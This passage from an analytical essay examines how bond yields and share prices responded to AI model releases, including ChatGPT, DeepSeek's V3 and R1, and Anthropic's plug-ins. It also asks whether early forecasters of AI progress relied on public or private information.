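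Open-weight models are usually less advanced, and many come from China. But Björkegren found no consistent difference in yields when he divided releases by the models' performance, or when he divided open-weight models by country. He also found no meaningful difference between releases after which Metaculus forecasts moved earlier and those after which they moved later, which conflicts with Andrews and Farboodi's main result. Mixing open and closed models may have hidden a difference. When he divided releases by both openness and the direction of the forecasts, good news seemed to lower yields more for closed models, but the estimates were extremely imprecise. When Andrews and Farboodi added 14 releases by Meta and DeepSeek, which mostly publish open-weight models, yields still fell around good news, but the evidence was weaker.

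### Lower growth or less risk of extinction

According to the interest-rate argument, signs of faster AI progress should raise yields. Andrews told MIT Sloan that he had thought growth expectations might rise and was "very, very surprised" to find the opposite.

If the theory is right, investors must have become more pessimistic about growth or less worried about extreme outcomes. Andrews and Farboodi tried to work out how much their views would have had to change. They used forward rates, the interest rates that today's bond prices imply for a future period, starting ten years ahead. In their model, for a period ending in year h,

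change in forward rate = σ × Δg + Δδ − (σ²/2) × (h − 10) × Δv

Δg is the change in expected long-run growth, and Δv is the change in the variance of investors' estimates of it. Δδ is the change in the yearly chance of an event that makes bonds irrelevant, such as human extinction or unlimited abundance. As in the Ramsey rule, σ measures how quickly extra money becomes less valuable to people as they get richer.

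Forward rates fell by about 0.098 percentage points per release at all the horizons examined. Greater uncertainty about growth would have lowered distant rates more than nearer ones, because the uncertainty compounds over time. Such uncertainty therefore seems to have played little part.

With σ at 2, the fall could mean that each release lowered expected annual growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases, this adds up to 1.47 points, most of the 1.8% growth that Chow and colleagues assume without transformative AI. It is hard to believe that investors came to expect near-stagnation while bidding up AI shares, unless other news between releases restored their optimism.

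The alternative is that each release lowered investors' estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 percentage points, or 2.93 points in total. Their estimate would then have had to start at 2.93% a year or higher, which compounds to at least about 45% over 20 years, and few bond traders can have believed that in 2022.

A comparison of ordinary and inflation-linked bonds also counts against this explanation. Extinction would make both equally worthless, so a lower chance of it should raise their prices by the same proportion. But around the releases, the prices of long-term ordinary bonds rose more than those of inflation-linked bonds. A lower chance of extinction therefore cannot explain the whole change, and investors may also have started to expect less inflation.

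Andrews and Farboodi's main interpretations in the 2025 version were lower growth and a lower chance of extreme outcomes. By July 2026, they were giving much more weight to models in which yields can fall while investors become more optimistic about growth.

### Safer government finances

Kung and Paron argue that faster growth makes government debt safer because tax revenue rises with the economy while much of the government's spending stays the same. They cite Congressional Budget Office estimates of what would happen if productivity growth were 0.1 percentage points a year slower for a decade. The government would lose $572 billion in revenue and save only $43 billion in mandatory spending, which includes pensions and health care. Growth that was 0.1 points faster would have roughly the opposite effect.

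They calculate that an extra 0.1 points of growth would make the government's debt worth $1.3 trillion more, even after allowing for higher real interest rates. If bond prices fully reflected this, they say, yields would fall by about 70 basis points. The debt has a market value of about $32 trillion, so its price would rise by 4%, and a 70-point fall in yields is right if the debt has an average duration of nearly six years. (They also give a figure of 101 basis points, which would correspond to a duration of four years.)

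This explanation requires much smaller changes in beliefs. If 0.1 points of growth lowers yields by 70 basis points, a fall of 10 basis points after a release requires about 0.014 points of extra growth. Thirty such releases would add about 0.4 points, which is quite plausible for a technology that investors take seriously.

It also fits PIMCO's estimate that about half the fall in long-term yields came from a fall in the extra return investors demand on long-term bonds. But Andrews and Farboodi found little sign that investors thought the government had become less likely to default. The price of insurance against a US default did not change much around good-news releases. Corporate bond yields fell too, and the gap between them and government yields did not widen. If only the government had become safer, the gap should have widened. The corporate bond evidence is not conclusive, because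 good AI news could also make companies safer.

Kung and Paron acknowledge that Congress might spend the gains on tax cuts, as it did with the budget surpluses of the late 1990s. Their explanation is also hard to reconcile with the evidence on open-weight models. If these models raise productivity too, their release should make government debt safer and lower yields, but Björkegren found that yields rose.

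### Gains that go to the rich

Caballero gives a different reason for low rates, a savings glut. AI does work that people used to do, and the income goes to the owners of the AI. They are mostly rich and save a larger share of their income as they get richer. Someone has to borrow or invest these extra savings, and interest rates fall until they do. In his model, the interest rate eventually settles at

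interest rate = ρ / (1 + θW)

where W is the owners' wealth, θ is the strength of their desire to accumulate it, and ρ is their impatience. If ρ is 4% and θW rises from 0.25 to 1, the interest rate falls from 3.2% to 2%.

Caballero considers the evidence from model releases consistent with this. But in the July 2026 version of his model, rates rise while companies are building data centres and fall only later. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields on inflation-linked bonds fell around good-news releases at every maturity they examined, and most at the shortest. That is hard to explain with lower rates in the distant future. In Caballero's January version, rates fall throughout the transition, which better fits the fall in short-term yields. He called that version a "possibility argument" and did not claim conclusive evidence.

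Another possibility is that the people who buy safe bonds lose income while shareholders get richer, as in Maresca's model. PIMCO similarly suggests that workers who fear losing their jobs may build up savings. The forward-rate calculation does not rule this out, because it tests for uncertainty about the whole economy, and individual workers can face great risk even when the economy's growth is certain. Farboodi told MIT Sloan that job losses and unequal gains were both consistent with the results, but that she and Andrews had no specific evidence for either.

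Björkegren's result may be indirect evidence that yield movements depend on who gains from AI. He cites research showing that open-weight models cost 70% to 90% less to use than equally capable closed ones, so more of the benefit should go to customers. If investors expect closed models to enrich a few owners and open-weight models to benefit many people, the two kinds of release could move yields in opposite directions. He mentions this possibility but also suggests that open-weight models lead more companies to borrow and invest. There have been too few releases so far to choose between these explanations.

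### AI investment can push yields up

These explanations don't mean that AI must lower yields overall, because borrowing to build data centres can raise them. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026) points out that this borrowing adds to the supply of long-term bonds. In Kitco's *AI building boom ripples through inflation-hit Treasury market* (2026), the investor Thomas Urano compares the spending on data centres to a federal stimulus package.

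Both effects have appeared since the study's sample ended. Dolan's *Bonds swept up in leap of faith on AI productivity* reports that yields fell to their lowest level of the year in February 2026 after a run of AI breakthroughs. Investors thought higher productivity might hold down inflation and let the Federal Reserve cut rates, though they were also adjusting to the nomination of a new Fed chair. Jason Thomas, head of research at the investment firm Carlyle, disagreed, arguing that an investment boom should raise real rates. Short-term real rates rose by about three percentage points during the internet boom.

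Yields then rose for seven months, partly because of AI borrowing. In October, The Straits Times' *Bond market’s big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles* (2026) reported that the ten-year yield had fallen by about 17 basis points in a week as the technology-heavy Nasdaq 100 index dropped by 5.5%. This time, bad news for AI companies had lowered yields. A new model mainly shows what AI can do, while a slump in AI shares suggests that companies may soon borrow and invest less. Investors therefore cannot tell which way yields will go just from knowing that there has been "good news about AI".

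### Did yields move by the right amount?

If the pattern around releases is real, at least some bond investors respond to AI progress, which counts against the claim that bond traders do not consider AI at all. But Andrews and Farboodi define transformative AI as having a large and sustained effect on living standards, a much weaker condition than the 30% annual growth in the interest-rate argument. A fall of 10 basis points could come from investors who expect AI to help the economy no more than earlier technologies did.

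The size of the fall also doesn't show whether investors gave the news enough weight. Judging that requires knowing how far yields should have moved, and economists disagree even on the direction. If faster growth should raise yields, a fall was the wrong response. If Kung and Paron are right that yields should fall, 10 basis points would still be too little for any release that justified raising expected growth by 0.1 percentage points.

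If investors reacted slowly, yields would keep falling after the release. Björkegren found that the changes built up in the days before each release and then leveled off, which suggests that investors absorbed the news fairly quickly. But a window of a few weeks cannot detect an adjustment that takes years, and investors can respond promptly to every new model while still being badly wrong about AI overall.

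The direction of the average change is more suggestive. If prices are efficient, good and bad surprises should roughly cancel out over many releases. A repeated fall in yields suggests that investors were repeatedly surprised in the same direction, as many forecasters of benchmark scores were. Metaculus's forecast of the chance of human-level AI by 2040 gives some support for this. It rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points even around the 13 releases that seemed to be bad news, compared with 1.3 points around the other 17. This could also explain why yields did not rise around those 13 releases. However, almost all of the increases in the forecast came in 2022 and 2023, because it was consistently above 95% by autumn 2023.

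Björkegren's pooled average of about zero weakens the case for repeated surprise, because an investor in 2023 had no obvious reason to expect closed and open-weight models to have opposite effects. Andrews and Farboodi published the first version of their paper in July 2025, and since then investors could have read about the pattern and bought bonds before the next closed release. If enough did, the falls in yields should come earlier or disappear. Only seven of the 30 releases came after that date, which is too few to tell whether this has happened.

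## How quickly do share prices respond to AI capability news?

Bond yields are a poor guide to how fast investors react, because economists disagree about which way AI should move them. The effect of transformative AI on share prices is also unclear, but narrower news is often clearly good or bad for particular companies. For example, a tool that drafts contracts is bad for a company that sells contract software. If we know when the tool became public, we can measure how long the company's shares took to fall, although it is harder to show that the tool caused the fall.

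### The two weeks after ChatGPT's release

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Eisfeldt, Schubert and colleagues (2024), in *The Labor Impact of Generative AI on Firm Values*, studied what happened to companies whose staff did the kind of work it could help with. They started from 19,265 tasks that make up 923 American occupations. A language model read the description of each task and judged whether ChatGPT would let people do it more efficiently. This gave each occupation an exposure score, and a company's exposure was the average over its workforce:

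company's exposure = sum over occupations of (share of staff × occupation's exposure)

The staffing data came from LinkedIn and other online profiles and covered 2,518 listed companies. IBM and S&P Global scored high, while Starbucks and Walmart scored low.

Eisfeldt and colleagues then sorted the companies into five groups by exposure. After adjusting for market-wide movements, the most exposed group beat the least exposed by 0.44% a day from 30 November to 14 December, or almost 5% over the 11 trading days. The result was similar when they left out technology and professional services companies, so a rise in AI-related shares does not fully explain the gap.

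The researchers chose the two-week period based on how much people were discussing ChatGPT on Twitter, so it doesn't measure how long prices took to adjust. But a one-week period gave similar results. They found no clear trend before the release, and the gap did not close in the following three months. Investors therefore seem to have started adjusting within days and finished by about the middle of December.

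Share prices took two weeks to respond to ChatGPT's release. They would have responded sooner in a textbook efficient market, since anyone could try ChatGPT and a million people did so within five days. But investors also had to work out which companies' staff it would affect, and researchers needed a language model and millions of job profiles to do that. Two weeks seems quite fast for such a task.

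This is still only one event, and other news favouring office-based companies in those 11 days would have produced the same pattern. The gap widened again in early March 2023, shortly before the release of GPT-4. Eisfeldt and colleagues think investors may have been anticipating the new model, but they could not test this properly because its existence was already widely known. Silicon Valley Bank also collapsed that month, which moved many share prices.

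### From DeepSeek's V3 to Nvidia's fall

The best-known case of a delay is Nvidia's fall in January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released two cheap and capable models. This is what was public on each date:

- **26–30 December 2024.** DeepSeek released V3. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) claimed performance comparable to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It put the training cost at 2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million, not counting earlier research, and mentioned a reasoning model called R1. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out on 26 December that Meta had used 11 times as many chip-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. By 30 December, Cheng (2024), in *China's new AI model claims to beat competitors*, had reported the low cost to general readers.
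- **20 January 2025.** DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's o1 at mathematical and scientific reasoning. Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, gives its price as $2.19 per million output tokens, against $60 for OpenAI's o1-preview. US markets were closed for a public holiday.
- **21–24 January.** AI specialists were already discussing R1 on the 21st. AI Street, a newsletter, reports that a blog post by a former hedge fund analyst, "The Short Case for Nvidia Stock", caught investors' attention a few days later. In the same week, Meta and the Stargate project announced huge spending on data centres, which was good news for Nvidia.
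- **25–26 January.** DeepSeek's app reached first place in Apple's App Store over the weekend, according to Fox Business' *China's DeepSeek derails Nasdaq, Nvidia, AI darlings*. On Sunday the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called R1 "AI's Sputnik moment".
- **27 January.** Nvidia fell by 17% and lost almost $600 billion in market value. The power companies Constellation and Vistra, which investors had bought as suppliers to data centres, fell by 20% or more during the day.

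The fall came on the fifth trading day after R1's release and a month after V3's.

Much of this is explained by investors being slow to notice the news. On the day of the fall, McKenna (2025), in *Nvidia sheds $600 billion in market cap*, reported that DeepSeek had developed its new model for under $6 million. That figure came from the V3 report, which had been public since December. Otto also thinks that R1 and the app's popularity made investors more aware of V3's efficiency. According to *Group dynamics of engagement with AI topics on Bluesky* (2026), machine-learning circles noticed R1 immediately, and wider public attention peaked on 27 January. But the researchers based that date partly on the market's reaction, so it is not independent evidence that attention caused the fall.

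The app's success was new information, but the losses on 27 January were concentrated among companies that supply chips and power, which fits the older news that AI might need less computing. If the app had been the main news, companies with rival chatbots should have fallen most. Alphabet fell by 4.2% and Microsoft by 2.1%, while Meta rose by 1.9%. The app may still have mattered indirectly, by persuading people that a cheap model could be good.

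Investors also had some reason to wait. The training cost was DeepSeek's own figure, and many analysts doubted it. R1's running cost was easier to check, because anyone could download the model and measure it, but doing that and working out the consequences for chip sales would take at least a few days.

Was the fall an overreaction? Cheaper AI does not necessarily reduce spending on chips, because people use more of it. Suppose the amount of AI that people use is proportional to p^(−ε), where p is the cost of each unit. Total spending is then proportional to

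p × p^(−ε) = p^(1 − ε)

If costs fall to a tenth, spending falls by 37% when the price elasticity of demand (ε) is 0.8 and rises by 58% when it is 1.2. Nobody knew ε in January 2025, so either a sharp fall or a rise in Nvidia's shares was defensible.

Demand for chips in fact grew, as Nvidia's later sales show. Taboga estimates that weekly use of OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes users' requests to many models, rose about a hundredfold between January 2025 and July 2026. Nvidia's shares regained part of their loss the next day and the rest by mid-2025. In hindsight the fall was too large, but some of the later demand came from AI agents, and investors could not have been sure that agents would spread so quickly.

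*Open-source Generative AI and Firm Value* (Zhao, 2025) found that US companies with high exposure to generative AI gained 1.2% relative to others around DeepSeek's release. The gain was larger for companies that were short of money, which suggests that investors expected cheaper AI to help its users.

Prices moved faster when another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Between the close on 15 July and the close on 17 July, the rival Chinese developers Zhipu AI and MiniMax fell by 35% and 17%, while Nvidia fell by only 4.6%. Taboga attributes this gap to K3 costing nearly as much to use as the leading American models, which made it bad news for its direct competitors but did not suggest that AI needed fewer chips. Investors may also have learned to watch Chinese releases more closely. But chip shares were falling that week for other reasons, and the war with Iran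 had escalated again. Taboga also relied on market commentary to date both reactions, so the difference in speed is not very precise.

### Late news and other investors' reactions

A delayed fall in a share price can come from investors who have only just read the news or from investors reacting to one another, and these two causes have different consequences.

Suppose some news justifies an 8.5% fall in a share's price. If only a fifth of investors read it on the first day, the price might fall by 1.7% that day and by the remaining 6.8% over the following week, then stay at that lower level. This is a delayed move, and anyone who read the news on the first day could have predicted the later falls.

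Now suppose everyone reads the news at once, but each fall of 1% frightens other investors into selling enough to cause a further fall of 0.5%. The total is

8.5% × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + …) = 8.5% / (1 − 0.5) = 17%

Half of this fall has nothing to do with the news, so the price should recover once investors have examined the news properly. A delayed response to news should not reverse, but a reaction to other people's selling often will. By this test, the rise in exposed companies after ChatGPT looks like gradual absorption of news. Nvidia's fall may have combined a delay of several days with excessive selling afterward.

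Responding to other investors can be reasonable. Someone who can't judge a technical report may reasonably take a sudden fall in the share price as a sign that people who can judge it are selling, like the uninformed traders in Grossman and Stiglitz's model.

Traders may also understand the news but wait to act until they expect other investors to react. A fund manager who read about R1 on 21 January might have thought that it was bad for Nvidia but that other investors would ignore it, so selling early would gain nothing. By Sunday evening, the app's ranking and Andreessen's post had made it obvious that everyone would hear about DeepSeek. Prices alone can't show whether traders waited for this reason or were slow to notice the news, since either would produce a quiet week and then a sudden fall.

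### The fall in software shares in early 2026

On Friday 30 January 2026, Anthropic released plug-ins that adapted Claude Cowork, an assistant that writes documents and organises files, to legal, sales, marketing and data-analysis work. The following Tuesday, shares in Thomson Reuters, which owns the legal database Westlaw, fell by nearly 18% at one point, according to Reuters' *Anthropic's new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Zahn (2026), in *Why a new AI tool hammered some software stocks this week*, reports a fall of more than 15% at LegalZoom, which sells legal documents online.

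Software shares were already falling when Anthropic's plug-ins came out, so investors' apparent response time of two trading days may be misleading. Reuters described an existing sell-off that had "deepened". ITPro's *Why Anthropic sent software stocks into freefall* says that an index of large American software and services companies fell for six straight days, starting around 28 January, and lost $830 billion. The plug-ins can explain why legal and data companies fell so far on Tuesday, but not why software shares had started falling.

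Most of the capability was already public when the plug-ins appeared. They adapted an existing assistant, and Anthropic's best model at the time had been on sale since November. Anthropic did not release its next major model, Claude Opus 4.6, until 5 February. An investor who had tried the November model on legal research in December could have seen the threat to Westlaw about two months before the shares fell.

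That investor could not have known that Anthropic would start selling tools designed for lawyers. Until then, Thomson Reuters might have hoped to be a customer that used Claude to improve its own products. The plug-ins made Anthropic look more like a competitor. That was news about Anthropic's strategy, and a good reason to sell Thomson Reuters shares even if Claude had not improved. The episode is therefore weaker evidence that investors had neglected public information than the delayed reaction to V3's training cost.

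Later reactions were quicker. When Anthropic released Opus 4.6 and promoted it for financial analysis, shares in financial services companies fell the same day, according to Semafor's *Software stock rout deepens as new Claude tool targets financial work* (2026). By then many investors were watching for the next industry Anthropic might enter.

*AI Agents in Financial Markets* (2026) examined the three trading days around further AI news on 24 February. Shares in companies that maintain older computer systems fell by an average of 6.4% more than the market's movements would predict, while other groups did better. The paper describes this result as exploratory, and it covers only a few dates, but it suggests that investors were distinguishing between companies whose work AI could replace and those it threatened less, rather than selling all software companies in a panic.

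### The response to OpenAI's Astra

Investors could first respond to GPT-6 Astra on Tuesday 8 September 2026, after a long weekend during which Nvidia's Jensen Huang called it AGI. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, rose 15% that day. SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI, rose 2%, and Nvidia fell 2%.

Judging by Nvidia alone, investors seem to have ignored Astra or thought Nvidia's price already reflected it. Gil Luria told Roytburg that they were instead buying the companies that depend most on OpenAI. In his view, Astra put OpenAI back in the lead for the first time in about a year. That is mainly news about which developer is ahead, so it should help OpenAI's partners more than a chipmaker that sells to everyone. He added that traders sell Nvidia to raise money for shares such as CoreWeave.

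A 2% fall is also well within Nvidia's normal daily movements. CoreWeave's rise is harder to dismiss, but its debts make its shares very sensitive to good news. Suppose a company has assets worth $100 billion and debts of $80 billion, so its shares are worth $20 billion. If the assets gain 3% in value, the shares gain $3 billion, or 15%. Investors may therefore have changed their view of CoreWeave's business only slightly.

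OpenAI announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem that same Tuesday, so some buyers may have been responding to that rather than to Astra. The prices show that at least some shares moved on the first trading day, but not which news moved them.

### Average reactions to many releases

These cases are famous partly because prices moved so much. Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026), in *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, provide a broader test. They used OpenRouter's records to measure the weekly growth in AI use, spending and active users. A company's exposure was how closely its shares had followed that growth over the previous 13 weeks, after allowing for the whole market. They then compared the most exposed fifth of companies with the least exposed fifth around 29 releases by leading developers and 36 by others:

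| Trading days after release | Lead of exposed companies, leading developers' releases | Lead of exposed companies, other releases |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| 0 to 5 | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| 0 to 5, adjusted for other common influences on shares | 0.9% | 0.3% |

After a leading release, the exposed companies' share prices made a little under half of their move in the first two trading days and the rest by the end of the following week. This estimate excludes the gains these companies were making anyway. In weeks without a leading release, they beat the others by 0.34%, which is about 0.14% over two trading days and 0.41% over six. Subtracting this leaves roughly 0.6% for the first two days and 1.3% for all six. Without the adjustment, well over half of the reaction appears to come after the first two days.

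Some of that apparent delay may not be real. Developers often release models within days of one another, as OpenAI and Google did in May 2024, so what looks like a late response to one release can be a prompt response to the next. DeepSeek's R1 is also among the 29 releases, and Nvidia's fall happened within its six-day window. The adjusted lead of 0.9% is only weakly significant, and for the other releases it is indistinguishable from zero.

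The exposure measure also produces some odd rankings. The most exposed large company was AppLovin, which helps app developers advertise, and retailers as a group were more exposed than technology companies. Each estimate rests on only 13 weekly observations, so some of the rankings must be due to chance. The study is therefore better evidence about the timing of reactions than about which companies investors expect to benefit.

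Shares in exposed companies also started to pull ahead before the leading developers released their models. Measured from five days before release, their lead reached about 3.5%, so roughly half of it came before the release. Rumours or hints from developers may explain this, as with the early moves in bond yields.

The lead levelled off about five trading days after a release. If that is typical, the week Nvidia's shares took to respond to R1 was not unusually long, but the month they took after V3 was. Some of the adjustment could still have happened more slowly, during the ordinary weeks when exposed companies kept gaining 0.34%. Because of the joint hypothesis problem, that steady gain could reflect either underreaction or a reward for risk.

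## Did the people who saw it early use public or private information?

The share-price studies measure delays of days or weeks, but some people recognised how far AI would go years before most investors did. If these people relied on published papers, investors could have reached the same view. Investors' slowness is easier to excuse if these people had seen unreleased models or had friends inside the companies.

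### Three forecasts from outside the big companies

In December 2009 Shane Legg, a postdoctoral researcher in London, wrote on his blog that human-level AI was most likely to arrive in 2025. His mean estimate was 2028, and he put a 90% probability on it arriving between 2018 and 2036. He co-founded the AI company DeepMind the next year. His main evidence was the steady growth of computing power, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil had publicised a decade earlier, and published research on how brains learn from rewards. Legg had written his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence, so he understood this material better than most readers would have, but there was no powerful unreleased model for him to see.

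At the end of 2011 he kept the same dates and added that he expected an "impressive proto-AGI" within eight years. He meant a single system that had learned basic vision, hearing, movement and language rather than being programmed with them. No such system existed by the end of 2019. DeepMind released Gato, which could caption pictures, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm, in May 2022, but even it could not process sound.

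Legg's main forecast is still open, even if today's models fall short of human level. He described it as a log-normal curve that peaks in 2025 and has a mean of 2028, which puts a little under half of the probability before the end of 2026.

Gwern Branwen published the first version of "The Scaling Hypothesis" in 2020, soon after OpenAI released its paper on GPT-3. GPT-3 had 117 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network) as GPT-2 and a very similar design, yet it could do new tasks after seeing a few examples. OpenAI researchers had also published scaling laws that January. Gwern argued that these scaling trends would continue, that larger networks would keep gaining abilities nobody had designed, and that OpenAI's rivals had not taken their own results seriously enough.

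All of that evidence was public. OpenAI gave Gwern access to GPT-3 only after the paper came out, but he kept revising the essay, so some of it may date from after May 2020. He attached few dates to his predictions, which makes them hard to score. The scaling laws he relied on also overstated the benefit of making models bigger relative to giving them more text. In 2022, DeepMind's Chinchilla beat a model four times its size by training on more than four times as much text.

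In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT was released, Daniel Kokotajlo published "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year story of what he thought would happen. He was then working at a small research charity called the Center on Long-Term Risk, and joined OpenAI the following year. The story included popular but unreliable chatbots, training runs costing hundreds of millions of dollars, models that worked through problems step by step, and American restrictions on chip exports.

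He expected AI to match human experts in 2025 at Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate and betray one another, but Meta's Cicero was already playing at about that level in November 2022. He also expected AI-driven propaganda and censorship to split the internet into separate ideological territories by the middle of the decade, which has happened much less than he expected.

The early forecasts by Legg, Gwern and Kokotajlo are clearer examples of using public information than "Situational Awareness", which Aschenbrenner wrote after working at OpenAI. But all three had spent years reading and arguing about AI, which helped them judge which papers mattered. A fund manager who came across the GPT-3 paper in 2020 would have had the same facts but much less idea what to do with them.

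### Investors who met the founders

Early investors had less evidence about the technology and more access to people. Peter Thiel's Founders Fund became DeepMind's first big backer after Legg and his co-founder Demis Hassabis approached Thiel around a 2010 conference on the future of AI. DeepMind had no product yet, and its first famous result, a program that learned to play Atari games from screen images, became public only in December 2013. Google bought the company the next month for a reported $500 million or more.

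Some of these investments do not seem to have been based on a forecast of profits. Elon Musk said he had put money into DeepMind to keep an eye on AI, not for the return. Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype who also invested, was mainly worried about AI's dangers.

Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, $1 billion in July 2019, is better documented because an internal email came out in the American antitrust case against Google. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, wrote in June 2019 that he had become "very, very worried" after comparing Microsoft's ability to train AI models with Google's. Google had published a language model called BERT the year before, and Microsoft had needed about six months to train its own copy of the large version. BERT was public, but only companies that had tried to copy it knew how difficult that was.

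Tallinn led Anthropic's first funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the next one, of $580 million, in April 2022. Anthropic was not selling anything yet, but anyone could look up the GPT-3 paper and see that several of its main authors had left to start the company. Hardly anyone outside a small circle could have bought shares, however. Bankman-Fried's case also shows that one good call doesn't prove good judgment. A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023, and the managers of FTX's bankruptcy sold the Anthropic stake for about $1.3 billion, long before the company's IPO.

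### Equally confident people who were wrong

Accounts of early recognition usually start with people who turned out to be right. Suppose 500 people each publish a confident date for some advance in AI, and each has a 1% chance of being right by luck. About five will look far-sighted, and interviewers will choose them over the others.

There have been plenty of failures to set beside the successes:

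| Who and when | Forecast or plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon, AI pioneer, 1965 | Machines able to do any work a man can do within 20 years | Wrong by decades |
| Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer, 1970 (he later disputed the quotation) | Average human intelligence in three to eight years | Wrong by decades |
| Japan's Fifth Generation project, 1982 | Computers that reason and converse within ten years | Ended without reaching its main goals |
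| Eliezer Yudkowsky, AI theorist, 2001 | His small team's AI surpasses humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010 | Did not happen |

Yudkowsky's forecast is the most useful comparison with Legg's. Both men knew the same chart of rising computing power, but the dates they drew from it were about 15 years apart. The chart shows how much computing power people will be able to buy, not how much a human-level AI needs. Legg may have guessed better because he judged that requirement better, or because he was lucky.

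Gwern had stronger evidence than anyone in the table. He was extending a measured relationship between computation and error that had already held over several factors of ten. Simon and Minsky had a handful of impressive programs and no way to measure how quickly programs were approaching human ability.

Investors' failures are easy to forget too. Vicarious was founded in 2010, the same year as DeepMind, and also hoped to build general AI by learning from the brain. Founders Fund and Musk backed both companies. Vicarious raised more than $100 million, and in 2022 a robotics company owned by Alphabet bought most of it for a reported $100 million. An investor who could see in 2012 that general AI was coming would still have had to choose between DeepMind and Vicarious.

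The comparison should also include confident sceptics. The psychologist Gary Marcus, for example, published "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT. Many well-informed people confidently expected the opposite of what the early forecasters did, so those who saw the progress coming were not a lucky few among hundreds of optimists.

Kokotajlo's second forecast, *AI 2027*, is a better test of his skill than his first, because he was singled out for getting the first one right. *AI 2027* overestimated progress in 2025, but by autumn 2026 AI was speeding up AI research several months ahead of the scenario's schedule. This is a respectable result, and it makes luck a less likely explanation for the first forecast's success.

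### What outsiders cannot see now

In 2020 the best evidence was in published papers, but by 2022 some of it was private. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. Bill Gates, who had followed the company's work closely, had challenged it to build a model that could pass an advanced biology exam, and expected this to take two or three years. A few months later, OpenAI showed him GPT-4 doing it. For the next half-year he had far better evidence than almost any investor.

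Today's equivalent is METR's study of Anthropic. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR could respond only by disclosing what kind of access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether a finding depended on them. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems.) Evaluators like METR can therefore know much more than they can disclose.

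From the released models alone, someone could argue that Anthropic's scores had jumped once, when its Mythos models arrived, and had otherwise risen at the old rate. Mowshowitz thinks the unreleased models made that argument hard to maintain. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart in several ways and found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as the earlier one also fitted well. Two of the unreleased models had the same dates as public ones and differed from them by less than two points, or about three weeks of progress at the chart's recent rate.

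The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist argues in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that nobody needed the private data to see the acceleration. Anthropic's scores on Epoch AI's public index began rising about twice as fast in late 2025. OpenAI's did the same in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress from around that time on three of its four measures. The exception was a test that gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools.

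If nostalgebraist is right, public information showed the speed-up but not its cause. Forecasts depend heavily on that cause. Anthropic may have sped up only because it adopted the new training methods a year after OpenAI, in which case its pace need not keep increasing. If AI is doing much of the research, as METR concluded, Anthropic's pace could keep increasing. METR based that conclusion partly on interviews, staff surveys and internal records that outsiders cannot examine.

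Some specialists missed evidence that was available to them. Mowshowitz points out that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its published documentation for Claude Opus 5.5.

Faster progress also makes a given delay more costly for outsiders. The progress they cannot see is

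hidden progress = speed of progress × time between training and release

If a company takes three months to release a model, outsiders used to be three months of progress behind. At 1.9 times the old speed, the same delay puts them behind by what used to be 5.7 months of progress.

Private evidence can also be less impressive than the public trend, as Naam found with OpenAI's internal data. Outsiders who assume that companies are hiding something spectacular may therefore be wrong.

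### Bets on release dates

Some insiders have apparently tried to profit from what they know. In February 2026 OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. OpenAI did not name the employee or describe the trades. Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026) reports that the analytics firm Unusual Whales found 77 suspicious positions tied to OpenAI events, held in 60 accounts. In one case, 13 new accounts bet a combined total of more than $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI unveiled its web browser. After the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, another new account made over $16,000 by betting that he would return, then became inactive.

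The firing is solid evidence that at least one person used private information. The suspicious accounts are weaker evidence, because analysts notice new accounts that win and have little reason to look at those that lose. A well-timed bet could also come from someone who spotted a hint on the company's website.

Even if insiders held all 77 positions, the bets would show little about AI progress. They were on whether and when something would happen, and an employee can know a browser's launch date without knowing how good the next model will be. But the bets do show that information leaves these companies before announcements, which makes leaks a more plausible explanation for the early moves in bond yields and share prices around model releases.

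### OpenAI publishes its loss record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a set of figures that, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes, AI companies usually guard as trade secrets. They show how well its models predict text after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data before the developer trains it for particular uses. OpenAI tests this on a fixed sample of its own computer code that the models have not seen. The measure is

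log-perplexity = −(1/N) × sum of ln(pᵢ)

where N is the number of tokens in the sample and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better. The table uses figures from OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* and converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability that a model gives to the correct token, assuming natural logarithms:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
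|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
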